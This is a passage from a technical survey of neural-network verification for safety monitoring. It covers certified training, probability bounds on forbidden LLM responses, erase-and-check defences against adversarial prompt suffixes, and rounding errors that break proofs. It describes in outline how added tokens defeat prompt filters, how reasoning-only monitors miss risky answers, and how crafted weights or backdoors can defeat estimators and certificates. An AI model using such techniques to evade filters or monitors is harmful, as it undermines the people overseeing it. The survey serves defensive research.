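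Progress on the larger changes has nearly stopped. With modern tuning, the plain interval method from 2018 reaches 35.35% certified accuracy at 8/255, almost the same as the best figure in the table. Newer methods have mainly improved ordinary accuracy, from about 51% to 57%. These results may be too favourable, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing training settings by their performance on the test images. When they used separate images to choose the settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method did worse.

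Certified training also leaves the verifier with a lot of computation. Ladner and colleagues describe six certified networks on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 cases, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on how easy a network is to analyse. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a wider network than the one in the table had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. The verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If all the unfinished cases were safe, the wider network would be more robust, at about 75% against 73%.

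A monitor could run such a verifier on every image and accept only those with a proof. At 2/255, it would raise an alarm on about 21% of the images that the network classifies correctly, and at 8/255 on about 38%. Some of these alarms would be justified because a small change does alter the network's answer. But a check that can take 1,000 seconds is far too slow for most uses. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of extending time limits to certify a few more images.

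### Designing for analysis or analysing afterwards

The strongest reason to design networks for analysis is that a verifier can prove only what is true. If a small change to the input alters a network's answer, even a better verifier cannot prove that the answer stays the same.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that better verifiers could add only a few percentage points to certified accuracy, and that any larger gain would have to come from changing the network. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network with published MTL-IBP settings for 2/255 and attacked it with a search for damaging changes. The network withstood the attack on 68.76% of images, so its certified accuracy can be no higher. The published certified accuracy for these settings is 63.24%, so a perfect verifier would probably add at most five or six percentage points. At 8/255, the corresponding figures are 38.06% and 35.44%.

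It is less clear how much accuracy an engineer has to give up to make a network easier to analyse. The Relusplitter networks show that the same function can be written in a form that is easy to verify or one that is hard, so some networks could become easier to verify without any change in behaviour. But adversarial training also reduces accuracy, even though it doesn't use bounds. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from requiring robustness, and an architecture that is easier to analyse would not recover that part.

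To design a network for analysis, engineers also need the specification before training begins. This approach suits a collision-avoidance network or a controller, because engineers know the limits in advance and the network can be small. Developers of a general-purpose model often discover new dangers after training and would have to retrain it for each one, so the approach suits such models much less well. They can still verify an existing model against a new condition if the tools can handle a model of that size.

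If a system needs a large model, the best compromise at present is probably to design only the last part for analysis, as in the robots described earlier, where a small network chooses the action. An engineer can apply certified training to the small network and verify it without analysing the large one, but the guarantee covers only dangers that depend on the small network's inputs and outputs.

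## Proving things about language models

The verifiers in the previous section start with ranges of input numbers. A language model's prompts are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no simple set of ranges describes them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model must try every prompt in the worst case, because any prompt it skips could be the dangerous one. If prompts can have any length, even unlimited computing time may not be enough. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* that verifying transformers is then undecidable, while it is NP-complete for networks with a fixed number of inputs.

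The products and exponentials that make transformers hard to verify come from a step called attention. In an attention layer, each token has a query vector q, and it compares this with a key vector kᵢ for each token i up to that point. Each of those tokens also has a value vector vᵢ. The layer outputs the weighted average

Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ).

The softmax turns the scores q·kᵢ into positive weights that add up to 1. Queries and keys both depend on the input, so every score is uncertain. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a score between −1 and 1. Each weight can then be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. If both values are 1, the output is always exactly 1, but interval analysis gives a range from 0.24 to 1.76 because it bounds each weight separately, without using the fact that they add up to 1.

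A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software draws one at random, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probabilities come from a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, apart from rounding, so every string is a possible response unless the software discards unlikely tokens. A guarantee about such a model alone therefore can't rule out forbidden responses and can only bound their probability. It also needs a program that recognises forbidden responses, which is usually another fallible classifier if the danger depends on meaning.

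### Bounds for small text classifiers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers, with much tighter bounds than intervals give. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), the early work was on sentiment classification, where a model labels a text as positive or negative. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, and the verifier tries to prove that the right label still scores higher than any other under any slight change to these numbers. A later method added the constraint that attention weights sum to 1, which removes the error in the example above.

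*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) compares four sets of linear bounds on image classifiers and also tests a sentiment model. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still considers only encoders, the kind of transformer used to classify text rather than write it. Its method looks for the largest change to the numbers representing the words that provably leaves the label unchanged.

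As in the safeNLP benchmark, the proof may not cover a paraphrase, even one that only replaces a single word with a synonym. The methods also analyse one run of the network that ends in a label, whereas a chatbot's reply can take hundreds of runs, each depending on the tokens generated before it.

### Bounding the probability of a forbidden response

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable, without bounding the network's arithmetic. An oracle, a program that judges finished responses, determines which ones are acceptable.

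BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities along its branches. One run of the model on an unfinished sequence gives the probability of every possible next token, so BEAVER can add all of them to the tree at once. When a sequence ends, the oracle marks it as acceptable or forbidden. At any time,

lower bound = total probability of finished acceptable responses,

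upper bound = 1 − total probability of finished forbidden responses.

Both bounds are correct whenever the user stops the search, because the lower bound counts everything unresolved as forbidden and the upper bound counts it as acceptable.

Suppose a model controls a door and responds with at most two tokens, each "lock" or "open". A response is forbidden if it ends with "open". The first token is "lock" with probability 0.7 and "open" with probability 0.2, and the response is empty with probability 0.1. After "lock", the model stops with probability 0.8, adds "open" with probability 0.15 and adds "lock" with probability 0.05. After "open", it stops with probability 0.6, adds "lock" with probability 0.3 and adds "open" with probability 0.1. BEAVER always examines the most probable unresolved sequence next.

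| Sequence | Probability | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | runs the model | 0 | 1 |
| "lock", unfinished | 0.7 | runs the model | 0 | 1 |
| "lock", finished | 0.56 | marks it acceptable | 0.56 | 1 |
| "open", unfinished | 0.2 | runs the model | 0.56 | 1 |
| "open", finished | 0.12 | marks it forbidden | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| "lock open" | 0.105 | marks it forbidden | 0.56 | 0.775 |
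| empty response | 0.1 | marks it acceptable | 0.66 | 0.775 |
| the other three | 0.115 in total | marks two acceptable, one forbidden | 0.755 | 0.755 |

Real models have far too many possible responses for BEAVER to explore the whole tree, so the user chooses a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved sequence has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches this point in fewer runs, because any verifier of this type must expand every unresolved sequence more probable than ε, and BEAVER expands only those. If responses have at most L tokens, there are fewer than L/ε such sequences. For 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs.

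The team tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, each with 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a bad response. In the privacy task, a response was forbidden if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from Enron's leaked correspondence. The team used pattern-matching rules to detect insecure C and C++ code in the code task, and a trained classifier to detect toxic text in the toxicity task. Responses had at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

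A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that more than 10% of the probability belongs to forbidden responses, and as safe if it proves that at most 10% does. If it proves neither, the prompt is undecided.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
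| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Verifying a prompt took about two minutes. The team compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with 4.4 times fewer runs of the model. On code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods gave similar results, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs. Sampling is inefficient because it has to generate a full response for every draw, and repeated responses don't improve the bounds.

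The factor of 7.6 applies only to proofs that allow no chance of error. The budget of 2,500 runs allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If half of them were toxic, an ordinary statistical test would rule out a toxicity rate of 10% or less, because a model with a 10% rate would produce such a sample less than once in a trillion attempts. Anyone who can accept a tiny chance of error could therefore identify many of the risky prompts by plain sampling.

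A safe verdict is also weak, since a model can receive one even if one in ten of its responses is forbidden. To prove that the rate of forbidden responses is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve almost all of the probability. On toxicity, it left an average of between 21% and 39% unresolved, depending on the model.

Each verdict covers one prompt, one oracle, short responses and one method of sampling tokens. If the toxicity classifier misses an insult, the proof misses it too. Testing randomly chosen prompts extends the results to a whole collection, but only statistically. For example, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence for each model that at least 42% of the privacy prompts in their collection are risky.

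BEAVER uses only the next-token probabilities, not the activations behind them, so it cannot be used to determine which activations a monitor should accept. A company that runs its own model could apply the same oracle to each finished response and block the forbidden ones, which would be an exact check for that rule. BEAVER would then bound how often the check interrupts users. BEAVER is more useful for models with published weights, because anyone who downloads one can remove the check.

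BEAVER can also test whether reading a model's written reasoning is enough to predict its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases from two reasoning models where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security rules. BEAVER still proved the final answer risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have accepted risky answers.

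### Checking a prompt with pieces erased

Attackers can get past a prompt filter by adding tokens to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which 12 well-chosen tokens reduced a trained filter's detection rate to zero. The paper's defence, erase-and-check, also runs the filter on shortened versions of the prompt and raises an alarm if the filter flags any version.

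To defend against additions at the end, erase-and-check removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. If an attacker adds a text α of at most d tokens to a request P, one of the shortened versions is P itself. Therefore

if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose α, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

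The guarantee assumes that the filter flags the original request. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a smaller classifier trained for the task flagged all 120 in its test set. These are ordinary test results, so a new kind of harmful request may still get through. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or hides it in a puzzle, because erasing tokens may never leave text that the filter flags.

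Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if the filter flags any shortened version of it, so false alarms can accumulate. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with the trained classifier, whose training data included shortened safe prompts. But a better filter cannot remove every false alarm. "How do I make a bomb shelter" is a harmful request plus one word, so if the filter flags the shorter text, erase-and-check has to flag the longer one. The safe test prompts came from ChatGPT, and real users may write more prompts of this kind.

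The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, protecting against 20 extra tokens at the end takes 21 checks. If those 20 tokens can form a block anywhere in the prompt, it takes 1,811 checks. If six extra tokens can be scattered anywhere, it takes about 1.3 billion. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens, on test prompts that must have been much shorter. For additions at the end, they also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught over 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it no longer guarantees that every attack is caught.

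Wadhwa and colleagues list several later methods that certify language models against changes to tokens or to the numbers representing them, and others that cover long conversations and an agent's choice of tools. These methods give statistical guarantees. A 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues computes a sound lower bound on the probability that a model produces harmful content, so it can prove that the model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

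### Replacing the model with something easier to verify

Agarwal and colleagues convert a transformer into a weighted automaton and analyse that instead. A weighted automaton is a simple machine that keeps a list of r numbers and multiplies the list by a fixed matrix for each token it reads. A final calculation on the list gives the probability of the text. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing and checking such machines.

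The conversion begins by rewriting a single attention layer as a running calculation. For a fixed query q, the machine goes through the tokens in order, keeping a running total of e^(q·kᵢ) and a running weighted average of the values. After the last token, the average is the attention output. The paper's formula then divides by the total again, which is a mistake because the average is already normalised. The calculation needs the last token's query from the start, so a machine that reads the text only once would have to keep a separate average for every possible last token.

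The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for the two joined. If every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton whose state is r numbers reproduces the model exactly up to the chosen length. Otherwise, the method gives an approximation and a bound on its error. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beginnings of up to two tokens already require about 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues have not applied the method to a real transformer.

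They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. If the differences in probability over all texts add up to at most ε, and the automaton never produces a forbidden text, then the model produces one with probability at most ε/2. This would be a useful bound, but the proof for the test has a gap. The test needs to reject differences between ε/3 and ε on short texts, and the procedure it relies on guarantees rejection only above ε.

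Jiang and colleagues begin with readable programs instead of a trained model. The programs use C-RASP, a small language that can count tokens and compare the counts. Researchers have conjectured that C-RASP can express exactly the rules that transformers can learn on short texts and apply correctly to longer ones. For example, a program that recognises balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts the text if the totals are equal at the end and the closing brackets never outnumbered the opening ones.

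The team translates these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and verifies them with an existing tool called Kind2. Kind2 can prove that a specification accepts every text, of any length, that a program accepts. This is the condition A ⊆ S for a sound check.

Jiang and colleagues combine this with a search that learns programs from examples. Whenever Kind2 finds a text that breaks the specification, the search adds it to the examples and tries again. With a limit of 300 seconds, this produced verified programs for 11 of 18 test languages, and verification took 6 to 48 seconds each. Learning from examples alone gave a program for balanced brackets that was wrong on 0.5% of test texts.

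No algorithm can verify every C-RASP program. The search also builds its programs directly from examples rather than extracting them from a trained transformer, so the proofs do not apply to any existing language model. But an engineer could use a verified program as the check itself, if the rule depends only on counting and ordering that C-RASP can express.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

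In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) work out how trained transformers operate, then use that understanding to prove facts about them. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. Each proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

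The models' attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1, so most of it goes to the largest number, which the models copy to the output. Because attention takes a weighted average, a proof can cover a long list of sequences by checking a shorter one. If a model is right on certain simpler sequences, each containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

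Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume worst-case errors. The operation counts in the last two rows of the table round to the same number because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the part of the model that copies a number to the output.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
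| Checks simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoids going through all triples of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximates the attention scores and the path around attention | 2 million | 28.3% |

Part of the loss has the same cause as the loose interval bounds described earlier. A proof can bound a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) with little computation by taking the worst case of each term separately, but this lets y have different values in the two terms. Moving the part of g that depends mainly on y into the first term reduces the error. Without this step, the 70.2% bound falls to 34.9%.

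A monitor could accept the sequences that the second proof covers and raise an alarm on the remaining 4.7%. The models are wrong on 0.08% of sequences, so about 98% of the monitor's alarms would be false.

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that small errors add up. Suppose 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01, contribute to a result. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100, but if the signs are random, it is usually around 1. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. This happened in a single layer, and a large language model has many layers.

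Later work has applied the method to other small mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the rotations of a solid. A better explanation of these networks led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a ReLU layer helps a network add numbers on a clock face, which earlier accounts had not done, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, since an accurate explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound. Grading explanations seems more promising in the near term than certifying large models.

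### Estimates in place of proofs

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the Alignment Research Center, which had funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from that work that provable guarantees are an unworkable long-term goal for large networks. A proof must rule out every way in which small errors could line up, and it is very hard to prove that there is no pattern. For example, nobody at the time had proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is the obvious estimate.

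ARC proposes making heuristic estimates for neural networks. Such an estimate assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a relation between them, and it changes when someone finds one. For the models that find the largest number, a heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the approach on networks with random weights and random inputs. Their method works through the network layer by layer, without running any inputs, and estimates the average and spread of the activations, along with more detailed statistics of how they vary together. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than random sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than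 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. This could be very useful for safety, because it takes around a billion samples to observe a one-in-a-billion event.

ARC says its larger plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Since 2025, its more specific research goal has been to outperform random sampling, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*.

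An estimate of the failure probability can be too low, so it lacks the one-sided guarantee of a proof. For example, an estimate that treats the failures of two safeguards as unrelated is far too low if both fail on the same inputs. Without information about how the failures are related, a proof has to allow for that case, so its bound may be far too high but is never too low.

Wu and colleagues prove a limit on their method's average squared error, but the average is over randomly chosen weights. If the limit is 0.000001, the error exceeds 0.01 for at most 1% of such networks. Trained weights are not random, however. Training may create relations that the estimate assumes are absent, and someone hiding a backdoor could create them deliberately.

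Training a model to lower the estimate makes this problem worse. The estimate can fall because the model has become safer, or because it has changed in a way the estimate fails to detect. The plan therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate during such training, and ARC lists adversarial robustness as a requirement.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If its estimates were consistently too low for some recognisable kind of network, it could correct them. They formalise this principle but also show barriers to building an accurate estimator for two test problems. An estimator that met this standard would still underestimate some dangers, because errors that average to zero include underestimates as well as overestimates. An engineer could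 add a safety margin to the estimate, but proving that the margin is large enough would again require a worst-case bound on the error.

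## Making the proof hold for the system that runs

The interval rules and linear bounds described so far treat weights and activations as real numbers. Most computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after nearly every operation. A proof that is correct for real-number arithmetic can therefore be wrong for the network that runs.

Double precision, a common number format, keeps 53 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, but the next number it can store is 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that works out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ before adding 1, it gets the correct answer, 1.

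Every unit in a network adds up a list of products, so the order of addition can affect every activation. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and combines the results. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the processor handles at once, and it can vary from run to run.

These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a proof only just succeeds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show that rounding can break verified claims of robustness. Jia and Rinard dimmed images until a verifier could barely prove them robust, then searched for a slightly altered image that the running network classified differently. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same kind of network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

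Rounding can also invalidate a rule for a single unit. In exact arithmetic, the function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always rises as x increases, so an interval rule can use SoftSign's values at the two ends of an interval as its lowest and highest. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that SoftSign sometimes falls in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits. It gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

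### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. Let f(x) be the exact output, r(x) the set of outputs that the deployed network can produce for the same input, and [a, b] the range that the verifier computes. The verifier is theoretically sound if f(x) always lies in [a, b]. It is practically sound if

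r(x) ⊆ [a, b].

A monitor needs practical soundness, because any harm comes from the outputs of the deployed network.

Their proof that the first kind does not imply the second uses the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³. A verifier that adds 1 + 1 first gets 2 and then 2⁵³ + 2. Double precision can store both exactly, so the computed range contains only the true sum, 2⁵³ + 2. A deployed network that starts with 2⁵³ and adds 1 twice rounds back to 2⁵³ each time, so its output lies outside the range. The argument extends to zonotopes and linear bounds. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested could be made to give a wrong answer about a deployed network.

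Knowing the order of addition solves the problem for interval analysis. If the verifier adds in the same order and precision as the deployed network, and rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, its range contains the computed value after every step. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Adding the largest numbers first does not always give the lowest result. For 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard.

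A verified-region monitor avoids part of this difficulty. It reads the activations that the running network produced, which already include any rounding in the earlier layers, so only the proof about the later layers has to allow for rounding. This works only if the monitor reads the same stored numbers that the later layers use, not a copy recomputed on another machine.

### When contradictory answers both count as correct

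To allow for rounding, earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Suppose a network outputs its input unchanged, the inputs range from 0 to 1, and an output above 1 is dangerous. One tool correctly proves that no input is dangerous. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit the input 1.00005 as a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct. The tolerance in effect gave the second tool a larger set of inputs than the first had checked.

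Ladner and colleagues explain that under the 2026 rules, the input in a counterexample must meet its conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the output without a tolerance. If the output meets the conditions for danger only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the organisers no longer penalise other tools for claiming safety. Two tools can therefore still both earn points for contradictory answers when the output is this close to the limit.

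The reference program also rounds, so a borderline case may be dangerous on one computer and safe on another. Keeping the software the same makes the competition's verdict repeatable, but does not show what would happen on other systems.

An engineer who deploys a network should prove that its output stays below the limit by more than the largest possible rounding error. A guessed margin is not enough. Jia and Rinard give the example of verifying a network against input changes of up to 0.1, then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. This guarantees nothing, because the verifier's own error has no known limit and the network's weights can magnify small errors.

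### Calculating a margin for rounding

Rounding bounds outward adds little complexity, but the deployed system must do its arithmetic in a known order. *TAO* (2025) notes that making execution repeatable reduces performance and takes engineering work. Jia and Rinard write that switching to a faster way of computing the same layer, or to lower-precision hardware, would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis.

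The alternative is a bound that holds for every order. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard result about sums of n products wᵢvᵢ. Apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero, and provided no result is too large for the format,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ|wᵢvᵢ|.

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 1 + 1 + 2⁵³, the bound is about 3, so the range around the exact sum includes the incorrect result 2⁵³. But the bound uses the products' absolute values, so it can be far too large when positive and negative products cancel.

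Murray applies this to a fast way of proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. Let m be the gap between the winning score and another score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast this gap can change, so if the input moves by at most ε, the gap shrinks by at most Lε. In exact arithmetic, the answer is safe if m > Lε for every other score. Murray's check requires

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

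where E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original input and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. A larger L cannot replace these terms, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The drawback is that the check certifies fewer inputs. The results in the last column come from measuring some of the rounding error with a second run in double precision, instead of assuming the worst case.

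| Task | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

A monitor that accepted only certified images would raise an alarm on 81% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 54%. This is mainly because CIFAR-10 images have large numerical values compared with the changes allowed, and the rounding terms grow with those values. The size of the network matters less, since a network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 percentage points on handwritten characters.

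The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. Murray also tested a version of DeepPoly that takes most of the rounding into account. On five image tasks, that version kept between 1.3% and 99.6% of the accuracy it could verify in exact arithmetic, while Murray's method with measurements kept between 76.6% and 99.9%.

Murray's method certified nothing in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits. For a sum of 3,072 products, the factor in front of Σ|wᵢvᵢ| is about 3.5, so the bound is useless. This is a serious limitation because, as Manino and colleagues note, specialised hardware may favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats. Some processors multiply in half precision but add in single precision, and Murray suggests that analysing this arrangement could make the bounds useful again.

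Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs containing parts of networks or whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so they are not yet practical for this purpose.

### Running the network on whole numbers

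Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no running total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. With 64-bit integers, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is always 1. Fixed-point arithmetic uses integers to represent multiples of a small step, such as 0.001. It still rounds after some multiplications, but the rounding error has a known limit.

Jia and Rinard describe a related method that can still use floating-point hardware. It restricts activations to multiples of s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁, so every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is within E of the exact sum and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum. For example, if the multiples are 0.01 apart, the error is below 0.005, and the computed sum is 0.3704, the exact sum must be 0.37.

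The developer has to convert the network to these coarser numbers, which may change its answers, and then verify the converted version. This seems to be the cleanest remedy for a small controller. For large models, developers would also need verifiers that can handle quantized networks, which Jia and Rinard described as relatively little studied.

### Checking the verifier's work

A verifier can also be wrong because of a bug in its own code. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of tests with hidden counterexamples, revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature verifier as close to infeasible. The usual alternative is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

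The network that computes y = |x| is a simple example of what such a proof contains. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and y is dangerous at 1.5 or above. The verifier splits the problem at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the constraints are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and x ≤ 1, and a dangerous case also requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5. Adding these gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. For each half, the proof lists the multiple of each constraint to add. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each sum is a contradiction.

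Such proofs can become very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) used a version of the verifier Marabou on 180 questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The average proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, and the verifier ran out of memory on 57 questions. Removing unneeded steps shortened proofs by 37% to 82% across six benchmarks and increased running time by 7% to 20%. It also raised the number of collision-avoidance questions answered from 123 to 140.

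The checker must be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker uses floating point, so it can make rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. Even with a perfect checker, a proof covers only the network as the constraints describe it. If they describe it in real numbers, the proof must also allow for rounding when the network runs.

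If a method is simple enough, engineers can verify the program itself. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this for a certifier that uses Lipschitz constants. They had found serious mistakes in an earlier, unverified certifier of this kind. For one model, the earlier certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust, but an attack succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

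One certifier computes with exact fractions, and the program verifier Dafny checks its code against the definition of robustness. Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for a handwritten-digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each verdict took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

This certifier still models the network in real arithmetic, and Murray later found that some of its certificates were false. In ordinarily trained networks, the false certificates involved changes of less than about 0.000002, and a search at the usual sizes of change found none. When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search refuted between 24 and 370 certificates per model at those sizes. Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for an honestly trained network in single precision, but a serious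 one if an attacker can supply the weights.

Murray's newer method rejects all the false certificates that were found and reduces the long CIFAR-10 computation to about 20 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the method's mathematics, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that implements it. Neither certifier yet combines verified code with a guarantee about floating-point execution.

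### A checklist for deployment

Ordinary mistakes in moving a network from one program to another can matter more than rounding. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate for the wrong padding or attention mask (the setting that determines which tokens a transformer may read) is still valid, but for a different computation. Its system uses the same definition of the network for running and verifying it, but does not verify the kernels, the fast graphics-processor routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication.

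The monitor's own comparisons need similar care. Floating point has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0, and testing whether NaN is above or below a limit always gives "false". A monitor that raises an alarm only if an activation exceeds its limit will accept NaN. A safe monitor accepts an activation only if it is at most the limit. If the format cannot store that limit exactly, the engineer should round it down so that the monitor never accepts a value above the true limit.

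The guarantee holds only under all these conditions. The system should compare its current conditions with the recorded ones at startup, and treat every case as an alarm if any differ.

| Item | What to fix and record | What can break the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A digital fingerprint of the final file, after any compression or merging of layers | Someone compresses or retrains the model after the proof |
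| Network definition | Operator versions, padding, masks and preparation of inputs | The exported network differs from the one that runs |
| Precision | The format of weights, products and running totals, the rounding mode, and the treatment of numbers near zero | A single-precision proof accompanies a half-precision model |
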